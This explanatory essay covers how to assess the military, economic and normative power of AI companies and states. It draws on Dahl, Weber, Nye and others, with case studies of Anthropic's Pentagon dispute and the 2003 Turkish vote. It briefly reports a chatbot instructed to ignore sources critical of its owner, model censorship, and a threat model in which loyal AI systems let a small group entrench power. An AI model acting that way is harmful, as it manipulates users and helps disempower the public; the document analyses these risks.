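# Military, economic and normative power of AI firms and states, and how to assess it

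## What is being assessed: whose power, over whom, to do what

Companies that develop AI, and the governments that regulate, fund and buy from them, hold several kinds of power. A government commands armed forces and raises taxes. A company may own the chips and data centres that AI systems run on, or decide who can use its best model. Both try to shape what people believe and which rules people consider proper. Power has long been hard to assess because people use the word for different things, and someone who has measured one of them may know little about the others.

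*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay by Stead and Hobbs, offers a serviceable modern definition of power: an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others.

### Weber and Dahl

Stead and Hobbs adapted their wording from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. An actor can therefore have power without getting his way every time. Weapons, wealth, charm and skill in argument all count if they raise that probability.

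In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in a way that could in principle be calculated. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over drivers when he sends them left at a junction where they would normally go straight on. A man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all do as he says, because they would have kept to the right anyway.

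Dahl wrote the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the change in probability, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is zero if A's act doesn't change how likely B is to do what A wants, however often B does it. M is negative if the act makes B less likely to do it, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request prompts the boy to go swimming instead.

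Subtracting what would have happened anyway matters in AI policy because firms and governments often want the same thing. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a study of relations between states and AI companies, reports that Google and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration to relax copyright limits on training data. The administration had already adopted a policy of lighter AI regulation. An observer could credit the firms with power over a decision to relax the limits only if the administration would otherwise have refused.

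Dahl also broke A's power over B into parts. The base is the resources A could exploit, the means are the threats, promises or other acts by which A exploits them, and the scope is the range of responses A can get from B. For example, a stock of advanced chips is a base, a warning to a customer that deliveries will stop is a means, and what the customer then does belongs to the scope. Dahl called the base inert because it doesn't change anyone's behaviour until A uses it.

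### Power over and power to

Dahl's definition concerns power over other people. Other writers have used "power" to mean the ability to bring something about, whether or not anyone else has to act differently. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, contrasted Dahl's view with one that defines power as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a good deal of "power to" in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this without needing anyone in Washington to obey it, and despite American export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China. One actor's power to build something can therefore limit another's power over that actor.

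The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes the "power to get stuff done" from political power, and its *Extreme power concentration* describes how AI might combine them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of undertakings that large have to persuade their workers that the work is good, or at least tolerable. A small group with enough capable AI systems could do the same work without having a workforce to persuade.

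An assessor needs to decide early which of these to assess. Evidence that a firm can train a leading model is evidence about its engineers and money. Whether the firm can make a defence ministry accept its terms of use also depends on the ministry and on who else is selling.

### Counting resources and observing outcomes

Scholars of international relations long treated power as something states possess, which could be measured by adding up resources such as wealth and armies. In the second half of the twentieth century, Dahl and others objected that power exists only in relation to someone. Dahl wrote that we can compare two actors' power by comparing their resources only to the extent that we can infer from those resources how other people will respond.

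People still count resources, and for decent reasons. They can count and compare chips or warships today, before any dispute has broken out. Outcomes come later, and crediting them to an actor requires a guess about what would have happened without it. It is probably sensible to treat a count of resources as a forecast and test it against outcomes. Stopping at the forecast is a mistake, and *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues for a composite score, lists it among the common pitfalls of measuring power.

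Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is an example of a rich actor that failed to get its way. On 19 November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. It still could not sell to the American military that day, because it had refused to drop two restrictions on how the military might use Claude. It had sought a contract that kept the restrictions, but it had no prospect of buying one. Money may well have helped it in another way, by making the loss of military business bearable.

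### Four forms of power

Writers divide power in various ways (the sociologist Michael Mann, for example, listed ideological, economic, military and political sources), but four forms cover most of what AI firms and states do to one another and to everyone else.

Military power is the ability to coerce or defend by force, including cyber attack. States hold it directly. In January 2026, for example, United States forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. AI firms mostly supply it to states. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, relays a report that the American military used Claude in that operation.

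Economic power is the ability to change what others do by paying them, or by granting or withholding goods they need. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, which gives the company a large base for such power. The United States used economic power when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

A third form, influence over opinion, is the ability to change what people believe or prefer without paying or threatening them. Singh and Reuel note that logs from Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Chinese government's 2023 rules on generative AI require outputs that accord with "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models accordingly censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.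 Both cases are evidence of an attempt to influence opinion, but it is harder to establish whether any reader's beliefs changed as a result.

Normative influence is the ability to change what people regard as proper or required behaviour, in custom, standards or law. According to Singh and Reuel, OpenAI and Microsoft took part in negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The member states, acting through the Union, made the Act binding. Singh and Reuel expect companies to follow its standards outside Europe too, because one compliance procedure is simpler to run than several.

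### Why firms and states are hard to compare

A state can tax, legislate and command force, while a firm owns assets under the law of some state, which defines the property, enforces the contracts and can change the terms of either. Weber distinguished power from a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", meaning the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, Weber wrote, but that alone does not give it authority. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. Nvidia's ability to set its own prices is power in the broader sense, whereas a defence minister has authority over a general, who will normally move troops when ordered to.

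Comparing firms and states in money tends to hide the difference between their powers. Singh and Reuel observe that the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI exceed the gross domestic product of many small countries. But a valuation is the price investors put on a company's future profits, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in a year, and neither measures the right to tax. 80,000 Hours compares more similar quantities, noting that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A company can still hold powers usually associated with states, as the British East India Company did when it had a private army and collected taxes.

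Firms and states also help each other, which makes any ranking of one against the other odder still. Singh and Reuel sort their dealings into four modes:

- State action reinforces corporate power. The Trump administration has backed Stargate, a venture that aims to put up to $500 billion into American AI infrastructure by 2029.
- State action constrains corporate power. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large platform that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover.
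- Corporate action reinforces state power. Chinese agencies have built DeepSeek's models into government services and surveillance systems.
- Corporate action undermines state power. Meta's platforms carried Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and they also carried dissenting news inside Russia until the Russian government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

A single relationship can fall under several modes in the same year, so the scheme classifies actions better than it classifies actors. Singh and Reuel concede that it has no quantitative measures, and that they cannot tell whether a company such as Meta meant to weaken a state or was only the channel through which others did. Intent matters under Stead and Hobbs's definition of power as securing outcomes the actor favours, so a firm that weakens a government by accident has affected it without exercising power. Dahl's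 M would count the accident, since it does not depend on what the actor intends.

### Framing the question

The question "Is OpenAI more powerful than France?" has no answer. Dahl explained why with an everyday comparison. He could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which had more power, because no valid method combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

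To be answerable, a question about power has to name the actor, the target, the behaviour at stake and the period. The actor has to be more specific than "the United States" or "Big Tech", since a ministry, a president and a court may pursue different aims. The behaviour has to be concrete enough that two observers would agree on whether it happened. The period needs dates, because a later ruling or a rival's product can reverse the answer. It also helps to write down what the target would probably have done if left alone before looking at the outcome, because people are good at finding a counterfactual that suits the result.

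### One pair, in both directions

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is unusually well documented because it went to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

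On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

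For the firm's power over the government, the actor is Anthropic, the target is the Defense Department, the behaviour is signing a contract that contains the two prohibitions, and the period runs from December 2025 to November 2026. The Department did not sign. The base of Anthropic's power was a product that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", and its means was refusing to supply that product on other terms. This gave Anthropic little leverage because the Department had close substitutes. Hegseth replied that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break.

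The answer changes if the behaviour in question is whether the government kept dealing with Anthropic at all. The company seems to have had some power over that. The government gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that it could not easily stop at once. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were very close to agreement. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks White House officials were discussing collaboration, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy the model. How much power Anthropic had is unclear, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done if a rival had offered an equally good model that month.

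The courts that heard the dispute disagreed about how much control a vendor keeps after delivery. The California judge found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. Its usage policy is a contractual promise with no technical means of enforcement. The appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation under another statute, looked at the stage before delivery. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority held that the Department "reasonably feared" manipulation of the design, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Much of the answer depends on timing, since the firm has a good deal of technical control over the next model but almost none over one the military already has.

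In the reverse case, the executive branch is the actor, Anthropic is the target, and the behaviour is dropping the restrictions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all of them, and it dropped most. That looks like real power, exercised through an ordinary contract demand, unless Anthropic would have relaxed them anyway. The ultimatum used far stronger means, but by late November 2026 Anthropic had not dropped the last two. This doesn't establish that M = 0 for those two, because a probability can't be estimated from a single case.

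The government had ample power to hurt the company. Agencies began cutting off access the same day, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An assessor should score this harm separately from any change in Anthropic's policy. The punishment may also have influenced other AI companies, since the California judge concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If those companies now accept "all lawful uses" more readily than they would have otherwise, the effect will show up in their contracts, and the assessor has to treat them as the target of the government's power.

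Courts then narrowed what the executive could do. On 27 August the California court held the government-wide ban, the bar on contractors and one designation unlawful. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, though only for Defense Department work. That ruling was enough to affect contractors that rely on Claude, because the government "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it likely will. An assessor writing in March would have credited the executive with power over the whole federal government and its military suppliers, but by October that power covered only one department's contracts.

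### Extreme concentration of power

Stead and Hobbs call this dispute a warning shot. They are concerned about a scenario they call extreme AI-driven power concentration, which is why the assessment of power comes up in work on catastrophic risk. In this scenario, AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough economic, political, military or ideological power "to severely disempower a majority of people", and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems but admits high uncertainty about its scope.

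The definition has three components, and each needs its own evidence. First, AI must enable the actor to acquire power. This could happen through unequal access to the best models or to hardware (Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity), or through combining AI with something the actor already has, such as a security service. Second, the actor must use that power to disempower most people, for instance by rigging political institutions, capturing income that used to go to labour, automating surveillance, or controlling what people can find out. Third, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed officers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate or mount a coup, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove that need.

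Market shares and chip counts help to assess the first component but reveal little about the other two. Nvidia could hold its 83 per cent share while courts, rival firms and voters checked everyone who bought its chips. The third component is also difficult to assess because, if nobody can reverse the order, an assessor who waits to observe the outcome will be too late to be useful. The assessor therefore has to work from resources and from arguments about how an actor might use them, which is the kind of evidence Dahl trusted least.

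## Does influence over opinion and norms count as a separate form of power?

Writers generally agree that armies and money are forms of power, but since at least the 1930s they have disagreed about whether influence over opinion and norms is a separate form or merely a result of the other two. An assessor has to take a side, because the choice changes the total. Counting only weapons, chips and cash understates an actor's power if opinion has effects of its own, but adding opinion counts the same power twice if it doesn't.

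The better case is for counting influence over opinion and norms as a separate form of power, but with some large reservations. Influence over opinion usually depends on other forms of power, and it is often too weak to change an outcome.

### Writers who counted opinion as power

In *Power* (1938), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell divided the ways of influencing a person into physical power over the body, rewards and punishments, and influence on opinion. He thought it only half true that opinion is omnipotent. The argument for its omnipotence is that armies are useless unless the soldiers believe in their cause or at least in their commander, and that banking would collapse if the average citizen had no objection to forgery. Russell objected that this ignores what causes opinion. Almost every European country in his day still had the religion that its government had professed in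 the late sixteenth century, which he attributed mainly to persecution and propaganda backed by armed force.

Russell described how persuasion and force work together over time. A new creed has no force behind it, so it has to win its first converts by persuasion. The converts may then capture a state and use it to expose everyone else to their propaganda. If that succeeds, most people come to believe sincerely and the state no longer needs force. The Catholic Church went through all these stages, starting with three centuries of persuasion before it captured the Roman state under Constantine, while the Quakers never got beyond persuasion.

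Russell's best example of influence that never relied on force is the rise of science. Galileo's opponents had force on their side and made him recant. Russell argued that scientists prevailed anyway because they offered people better ways to do things they already wanted to do, such as navigate and fire cannons accurately, and because anyone could see the results.

A year later the British historian E. H. Carr, in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), divided power between states into military power, economic power and power over opinion. He thought modern war had made opinion more important because it no longer distinguished combatants from civilians, so civilian morale affected the outcome, according to a passage quoted in MountainRunner's *Quoting History and the "new" predominance of engaging the people* (2008). Carr also noted how effectively Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia seemed to have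 used all three kinds of power, according to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*.

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), Michael Mann identifies ideological power as one of four sources of social power and traces it to people's need for meaning, norms and shared ritual. An organisation that becomes the main supplier of these can lead people it does not pay or police. His main example is early Christianity, which spread along the Roman Empire's trading networks well before any emperor backed it.

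The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" in 1990. In an article from that year, reprinted in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (Nye, 2023), he argued that a country proves its power by changing how other states behave, and that owning resources is not proof of power by itself. One way to change their behaviour is to get them to want what it wants. Nye later named three main sources of this kind of attraction: a country's culture, its political values, and its foreign policies when others see them as legitimate. In *Whatever Happened to Soft Power?*, Nye (2022) wrote that many organisations also have the power to attract, so the concept can apply to AI firms.

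Dahl studied who wins when people openly disagree. His later critics added the power to keep an issue off the agenda, so that the disagreement never reaches a vote. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British political theorist Steven Lukes went further and added a third dimension, in which one actor may shape what another wants so thoroughly that the other never feels a grievance. Bakalov (2019), in *Whither Soft Power?*, describes the conflict as overt in the first case, covert in the second and latent in the third.

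Dahl's formula can in principle cover influence over opinion. If A's broadcasts raise the probability that B does x from 0.2 to 0.6, then M, the amount of A's power over B, is 0.4, whether B acts willingly or reluctantly. But the baseline of 0.2 is hard to estimate, because nobody can ask a population what it would have wanted after twenty years of different broadcasts. In Dahl's example of threatening to fail his student Jones, he could at least ask Jones beforehand about his plans for the holidays.

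All these writers were mostly concerned with what people believe or desire. Ian Manners's *Normative Power Europe* (2002) is about what people regard as normal. It argues that the European Union had a power distinct from both armies and trade, the ability to shape conceptions of "normal" in international relations, and uses the EU's campaign against the death penalty as its case. The case is a good one, but it doesn't fully separate influence over norms from the power to offer rewards. Turkey abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 2002 while it was seeking EU membership, which is a very large reward. Countries to which the EU had nothing to offer would be a better test.

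### Does opinion just follow force and wealth?

Carr wrote that his three categories of power were separable in theory, but that power was in essence an indivisible whole. He found it hard to imagine a country keeping one kind for long without the others. He was also scathing about international norms. Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, explains that Carr regarded free trade, disarmament and collective security as slogans of the privileged, which helped the countries that preached them keep their advantage.

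Christopher Layne, a realist (a scholar who explains international politics mainly by states' competition for security and power), updated the objection in a chapter of Parmar and Cox's *Soft Power and US Foreign Policy* (2010). Nye had credited American soft power with helping to spread democracy and free markets in Western Europe after 1945. Layne replied that the United States had also given Western Europe military protection and Marshall Plan money, whose effects are much easier to trace. The CIA secretly funded magazines and conferences to win over European intellectuals, but Layne found no obvious sign that this tied Europe closer to the United States. He also attributed the end of the Cold War to the American arms build-up and Soviet economic backwardness rather than to the appeal of American ideas.

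Russell offers one reply to all this, because he held that economic power is derivative too. An oil company owns its oil because a government will use soldiers, if necessary, to keep other people off the land. But he also wrote that economic power "easily acquires a certain independence", and its owners can then influence the law it came from. Assessments of power include Nvidia's market position even though American courts and police protect its property. Opinion therefore can't be excluded because it derives from another form of power, since economic power would then have to be excluded as well.

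Carr's scorn for norms also proves less than it seems to. Wilson quotes his description of ethical standards as "weapons framed for the furtherance of interests". If they are weapons, they presumably affect the people they are aimed at, or the privileged would not bother with them. Other people can use them too. Edward Lock, in another chapter of Parmar and Cox's collection, recalls that Indian leaders used ideas of liberalism and democracy from Britain to argue against British rule. If opinion simply followed military and economic power, which Britain held, Indians should have interpreted those ideas in Britain's favour.

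Another of Layne's arguments is harder to dismiss. Even if a foreign country wins over the public, officials make foreign policy, and they can ignore or manage public opinion. Crowds across Western Europe adored Woodrow Wilson after the First World War, but the French and British leaders at Versailles defended their national interests against him just as stubbornly. In the early 1980s most West Germans opposed the stationing of American Pershing II missiles in their country, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government accepted them. After the 2006 congressional elections, which many people read as a vote against the Iraq war, President George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq.

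Nye replied to Layne in the same volume, accepting that public opinion only weakly constrains many governments but arguing that he thought Layne's version too simple. Influence can reach decision-makers directly. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, had picked up ideas in the United States that later influenced Gorbachev's reforms. Influence can also work through the public, by making a policy easier or harder for a foreign leader to adopt. In 2003 the Mexican president, Vicente Fox, wanted to support Bush over Iraq at the United Nations, but Mexican public opinion held him back.

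The Yakovlev example rests largely on what former Soviet officials said afterwards, and Nye accepted that ideas interacted with economic decline. The example doesn't show that the ideas would have mattered in a prosperous Soviet Union. Fox is a better example because Mexico depended heavily on trade with the United States, so its material interest favoured the opposite choice.

Layne has shown, at most, that public opinion affects decisions only if it can reach the people who make them. An assessor who credits an actor with influence over a public should be able to say how that public's opinion reaches decision-makers, whether through an election, a parliamentary vote or an adviser the leader listens to.

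### Resources mistaken for effects

Critics have also complained that the concept of soft power is unclear. Bakalov traces the confusion through Nye's own books. In 1990 Nye wrote that soft power "tends to be associated" with intangible resources such as culture. In 2004 he distinguished it from hard power (coercion and payment) by both the resource and the behaviour. By 2011 he accepted that almost any resource, including an army, could produce soft power, so only behaviour distinguished the two. Commentators meanwhile used the term for the resources themselves. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, described soft power as cultural and commercial goods, and then dismissed it as soft.

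An assessor can easily mistake resources for power. A film industry, a popular chatbot or a large social media following is a power base in Dahl's sense, but it may not change what anyone does. Nye made the same point when he replied to Ferguson that drinking Coke does not necessarily convey power to anyone. He added that students of military power also confuse the two. France and Britain had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but Germany won because it had a better strategy for using its tanks. Nye (2021), in *Soft power*, kept defining power by its results, as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants.

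This reply works, but if soft power means success at attracting people, it cannot also explain that success. Layne asked how Nye's claims could be proved false and what they add to existing theories about institutions and democracy. Nye answered that soft power is an analytical concept, not a theory. That is a reasonable defence of a concept, but it means that others must supply the predictions.

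Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025) offers the most practical answer. The words "hard" and "soft" combine two things, the type of capability and the way an actor uses it. Governments can use military forces to attract, as the United States did when its navy brought relief to Indonesia after the 2004 tsunami, and they can use cultural resources to coerce. It is therefore safer to classify an act by how it works on the target. A cloud company that offers a ministry free computing is using an economic inducement. If the same company persuades the ministry's engineers that its security practices are the right ones, it is influencing opinion, even though its wealth gave it access to them.

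Baumann and Cramer's assessment of soft power in *Power, Soft or Deep?* seems about right. They find Nye's concept too confused to be much use for analysis, but they think he was trying to describe something real and neglected, the power to influence what people want and not only what they do.

### Is attraction a kind of coercion?

In *Why "Soft Power" Isn't So Soft* (2005), the political scientist Janice Bially Mattern argued that attraction is a good deal more coercive than Nye had supposed, whereas Layne thought it too weak to count.

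In her view, attraction between countries is something speakers produce through what she calls representational force, a form of coercion exercised in language, and not something that arises naturally or through reasoned argument. The speaker tells a story that gives the audience a place in the world, and constructs it so that anyone who rejects it loses part of their sense of who they are. Her main example, recounted in *Traversing the soft/hard power binary* (Hagström and Pan, 2019), is Bush's declaration after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that others were either with the United States or with the terrorists. Listeners who saw themselves as decent people and enemies of terrorism could not comfortably reject both options.

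Nye conceded in 2010 that some American soft power works through what Bially Mattern calls verbal fighting, but not all of it. He argued that countries and groups hold too many different values for any one speaker to control the whole conversation. He also thought that one could distinguish indoctrination from free choice within soft power. In a 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he used deception to separate persuasion from coercion. All persuasion frames the facts somehow, he argued, but a speaker who deceives people takes away their choice and has begun to coerce them. In 2021 he returned to how voluntary the target's response is, using the example of "sharp power", a newer term for manipulative information campaigns.

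The line is easy to apply to a forged document but harder to apply to Bush's sentence, which deceived nobody and still made it hard to refuse.

Bially Mattern's objection does not make influence over opinion a form of military or economic power, though, so it matters less to an assessor than it first appears to. Bush's sentence involved no payment, and to the extent that it moved people who had no reason to fear American bombs, it did so by non-military means. Her argument is against calling this power "soft". She concluded that soft power continues hard power by different means, and she granted that it was preferable to war and conquest.

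Hagström and Pan go further, arguing that governments use representational force to prepare the ground for physical force, and also punish people at home who will not go along with the official story. Their example is the islands in the East China Sea that China and Japan both claim, where each government's account of itself as the peaceful party helps to justify its military preparations. If they are right, the two forms of power reinforce each other but are still separate, and an assessor who finds one should look for the other.

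### Four tests

Much of this dispute is about words, and we can replace a fair amount of it with questions that have answers. Four useful ones apply to a particular influence, with a named actor, target, behaviour and period, and the answers may differ from one influence to the next.

- Does the influence change behaviour without payment or threat? "Threat" has to mean a threat of material harm. If it included discomfort about one's identity, Bially Mattern's argument would settle the matter by definition. The most convincing evidence comes from people who acted against their material interest.
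- Does it vary independently of material resources? An assessor should look for periods when an actor's resources stayed put while its influence rose or fell, or the reverse. If the two always move together, a count of the resources already contains the information.
- Can the actor buy it at will? Some spending on persuasion helps, and how much it helps is a matter of evidence. The test concerns something stronger, whether an actor with enough money can reliably get the influence it wants when it wants it. If so, the influence is one of the things money buys, like office space.
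- Does counting it improve predictions of outcomes? An assessor can make one forecast from material resources alone and another that also uses opinion or norms, and see which comes closer.

An influence can pass the test on payment and threat but fail the others. It then works through persuasion, but money would be an adequate proxy for it, and a separate measure would not be worth the trouble. The test on prediction is the most demanding, and the one that advocates of soft power have least often tried to meet.

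### The Turkish vote of March 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States wanted to send its 4th Infantry Division through Turkey to open a northern front. The actor is the American government, the target is the Turkish parliament, and the behaviour is a vote to let the troops in. The influence to assess is America's standing with the Turkish public, which was very poor, and a huge majority of Turks opposed the war.

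Washington offered about $6 billion in grants, plus loans. On 1 March 2003, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against it and 19 abstained. It needed a majority of the 533 present, so it failed by three votes. Nye, who cites the episode in arguing against Layne, concluded that the Bush administration's lack of soft power had hurt its hard power.

Payment and threats fairly clearly do not explain the refusal. The deputies who refused turned down money for their country and annoyed its most powerful ally. Some may have feared losing their seats, but that threat, if it counts as one, came from voters whom nobody had paid or threatened to oppose the war. Opinion influenced the decision through the deputies' accountability to voters, the kind of route Layne thought was usually missing.

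American influence also varied independently of American resources. Layne himself describes an outpouring of goodwill towards the United States after September 2001, which faded as Washington moved towards war. The country's economy and armed forces did not shrink in those eighteen months. Nye notes that the United States lost a great deal of soft power during the Vietnam war and recovered it after changing its policies.

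Washington also could not buy the influence when it needed it. The large grants did not produce three more votes. In an older example from Russell, the Fugger banking family lent Charles V the money he needed to become Holy Roman Emperor, and he declined to repay them once he was emperor. In 2006 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, still hoped that slicker public relations would win the propaganda war, but Nye replied that even the best advertising will not sell a poor product.

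The Turkish case is less decisive than Nye made it sound about whether public opinion helps predict what governments do. American planners evidently expected Turkey to agree, since ships carrying the division's equipment were already waiting off the Turkish coast. Someone who had read the polls would have been more doubtful, but would also have been too doubtful about West Germany, where the government did what Washington wanted despite public hostility.

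Invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that one forecaster looks only at money and arms and gives Washington a 90 per cent chance of success in each country, while another also looks at opinion and says 50 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that lower scores are better:

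| | Money and arms only | With opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2003 (Washington fails) | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| West Germany, 1983 (Washington succeeds) | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Across the two cases, the forecaster who counted opinion does better, because the one who ignored it was confidently wrong about Turkey. If there were three cases like West Germany for every one like Turkey, the forecaster who counted opinion would lose, by 1.00 to 0.84. The value of counting opinion therefore depends on how often governments give way to it, and two cases chosen by people with a point to make cannot establish that. A better forecaster would also consider whether the government could hold its majority together, since Turkey's governing party lost the support of some of its own deputies while Kohl's majority in West Germany held.

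The Turkish case passes the tests of payment, independence and purchase, and gives qualified support on prediction. The margin was only three votes, so the case can't establish a general law.

### Anthropic and its rivals

Anthropic is a useful test case because it has tried to influence norms in two different settings. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stronger safeguards as its models reached specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The question is why Anthropic's rivals adopted the practice.

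Anthropic did not pay its rivals to do this and could not threaten them. It is less certain that Anthropic caused it. The British government had asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and all of them had reason to look responsible while legislators were watching. They might have published something similar without Anthropic's example, which would make M small.

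The independence test gives a clearer result. Google's parent company took in more than $300 billion in 2023, and Anthropic's revenue was a tiny fraction of that. If revenue determined influence, Google would have set the pattern and Anthropic would have copied it. METR, a small non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then part of another organisation, helped develop the idea behind the policy without having a leading model of its own. Still, others probably listened to Anthropic because it could train such a model, so its influence depended partly on material resources.

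Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon bears on whether money can buy normative influence. Anthropic used economic power when it refused to supply Claude without its two restrictions. Normative influence would have meant officials or rival vendors coming to regard those limits as proper, whether or not they needed Claude. There was little sign of this among the other vendors, who according to Hegseth had raised no such concerns. By November the company was vastly richer than it had been in 2023, and the Pentagon had still not accepted the limits. This is weak evidence about what money could do, because Anthropic may not have spent its money on persuading anyone, but it does show that wealth and normative influence need not grow together.

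A count of material resources would have predicted the Pentagon's response well and the spread of safety policies badly. The Department had other suppliers, which was enough to forecast that it would not give in. The difference may lie in how much compliance required others to give up. A rival could publish a safety framework with some staff time and keep control of what it said, but adopting Anthropic's limits on military use could have lost it a contract. On this reading, Anthropic could influence its competitors only when following its lead required little sacrifice. Two episodes are thin support for that, but an assessor can check it against others, and it is more useful than a single score for a firm's reputation.

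### Why opinion and norms need separate entries

Nye's concept of attraction and Manners's concept of shaping what counts as normal differ in practice, although they are often grouped under one heading, such as "soft power" or "ideas". An opinion is what a person privately believes or prefers, while a norm depends on what people expect of one another and on what happens to someone who departs from it.

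A norm can bind people who disagree with it. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it. Judges who favoured the death penalty could no longer impose it. Norms without a law behind them can also bind people who disagree, as long as each person believes that the others will disapprove of a breach. A profession may follow a custom that most of its members privately think is silly, because nobody wants to be the first to say so.

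A popular opinion, by contrast, may not bind anyone. Shogo Suzuki, writing in Parmar and Cox's collection, reports a 2005 poll in which 69 per cent of Australians had positive feelings about China and 58 per cent about the United States, yet Australia remained an American ally. Liking a country does not commit people to following its lead either. In a 2008 survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, large numbers of Asians, including 77 per cent of South Koreans, expected China to become the leader of Asia and were uncomfortable with the idea.

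Opinion and norms also require different evidence. An assessor can use a survey to learn what people believe, if they answer honestly. But an assessor who relies on that survey to find norms will miss those that people obey but dislike, and will mistake widely held wishes for rules. Finding a norm requires looking at conduct: who complies when complying is against their interests, what excuses people offer when they don't, and whether anyone punishes them.

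The distinction between opinion and norms matters in practice for AI firms. If a company's chatbot persuaded millions of users that the military should never let AI select targets, it would have great influence over opinion but might not change any contracts. Conversely, if every supplier comes to treat the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause as the standard term, it will bind companies whose own staff think it is wrong.

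## Measuring military and economic capacity

Soldiers, steel and computer chips can be counted, so they are easier to measure than opinion and norms, which an assessor has to infer from surveys and conduct. Political scientists have compiled counts of this kind for states since the 1960s. Their methods only partly apply to firms, because a firm can have a lot of what these counts leave out.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

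The most widely used count of national resources is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientists David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. It combines two military indicators (spending and personnel), two industrial indicators (iron and steel production, and energy consumption) and two demographic indicators (total and urban population). The latest edition, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022.

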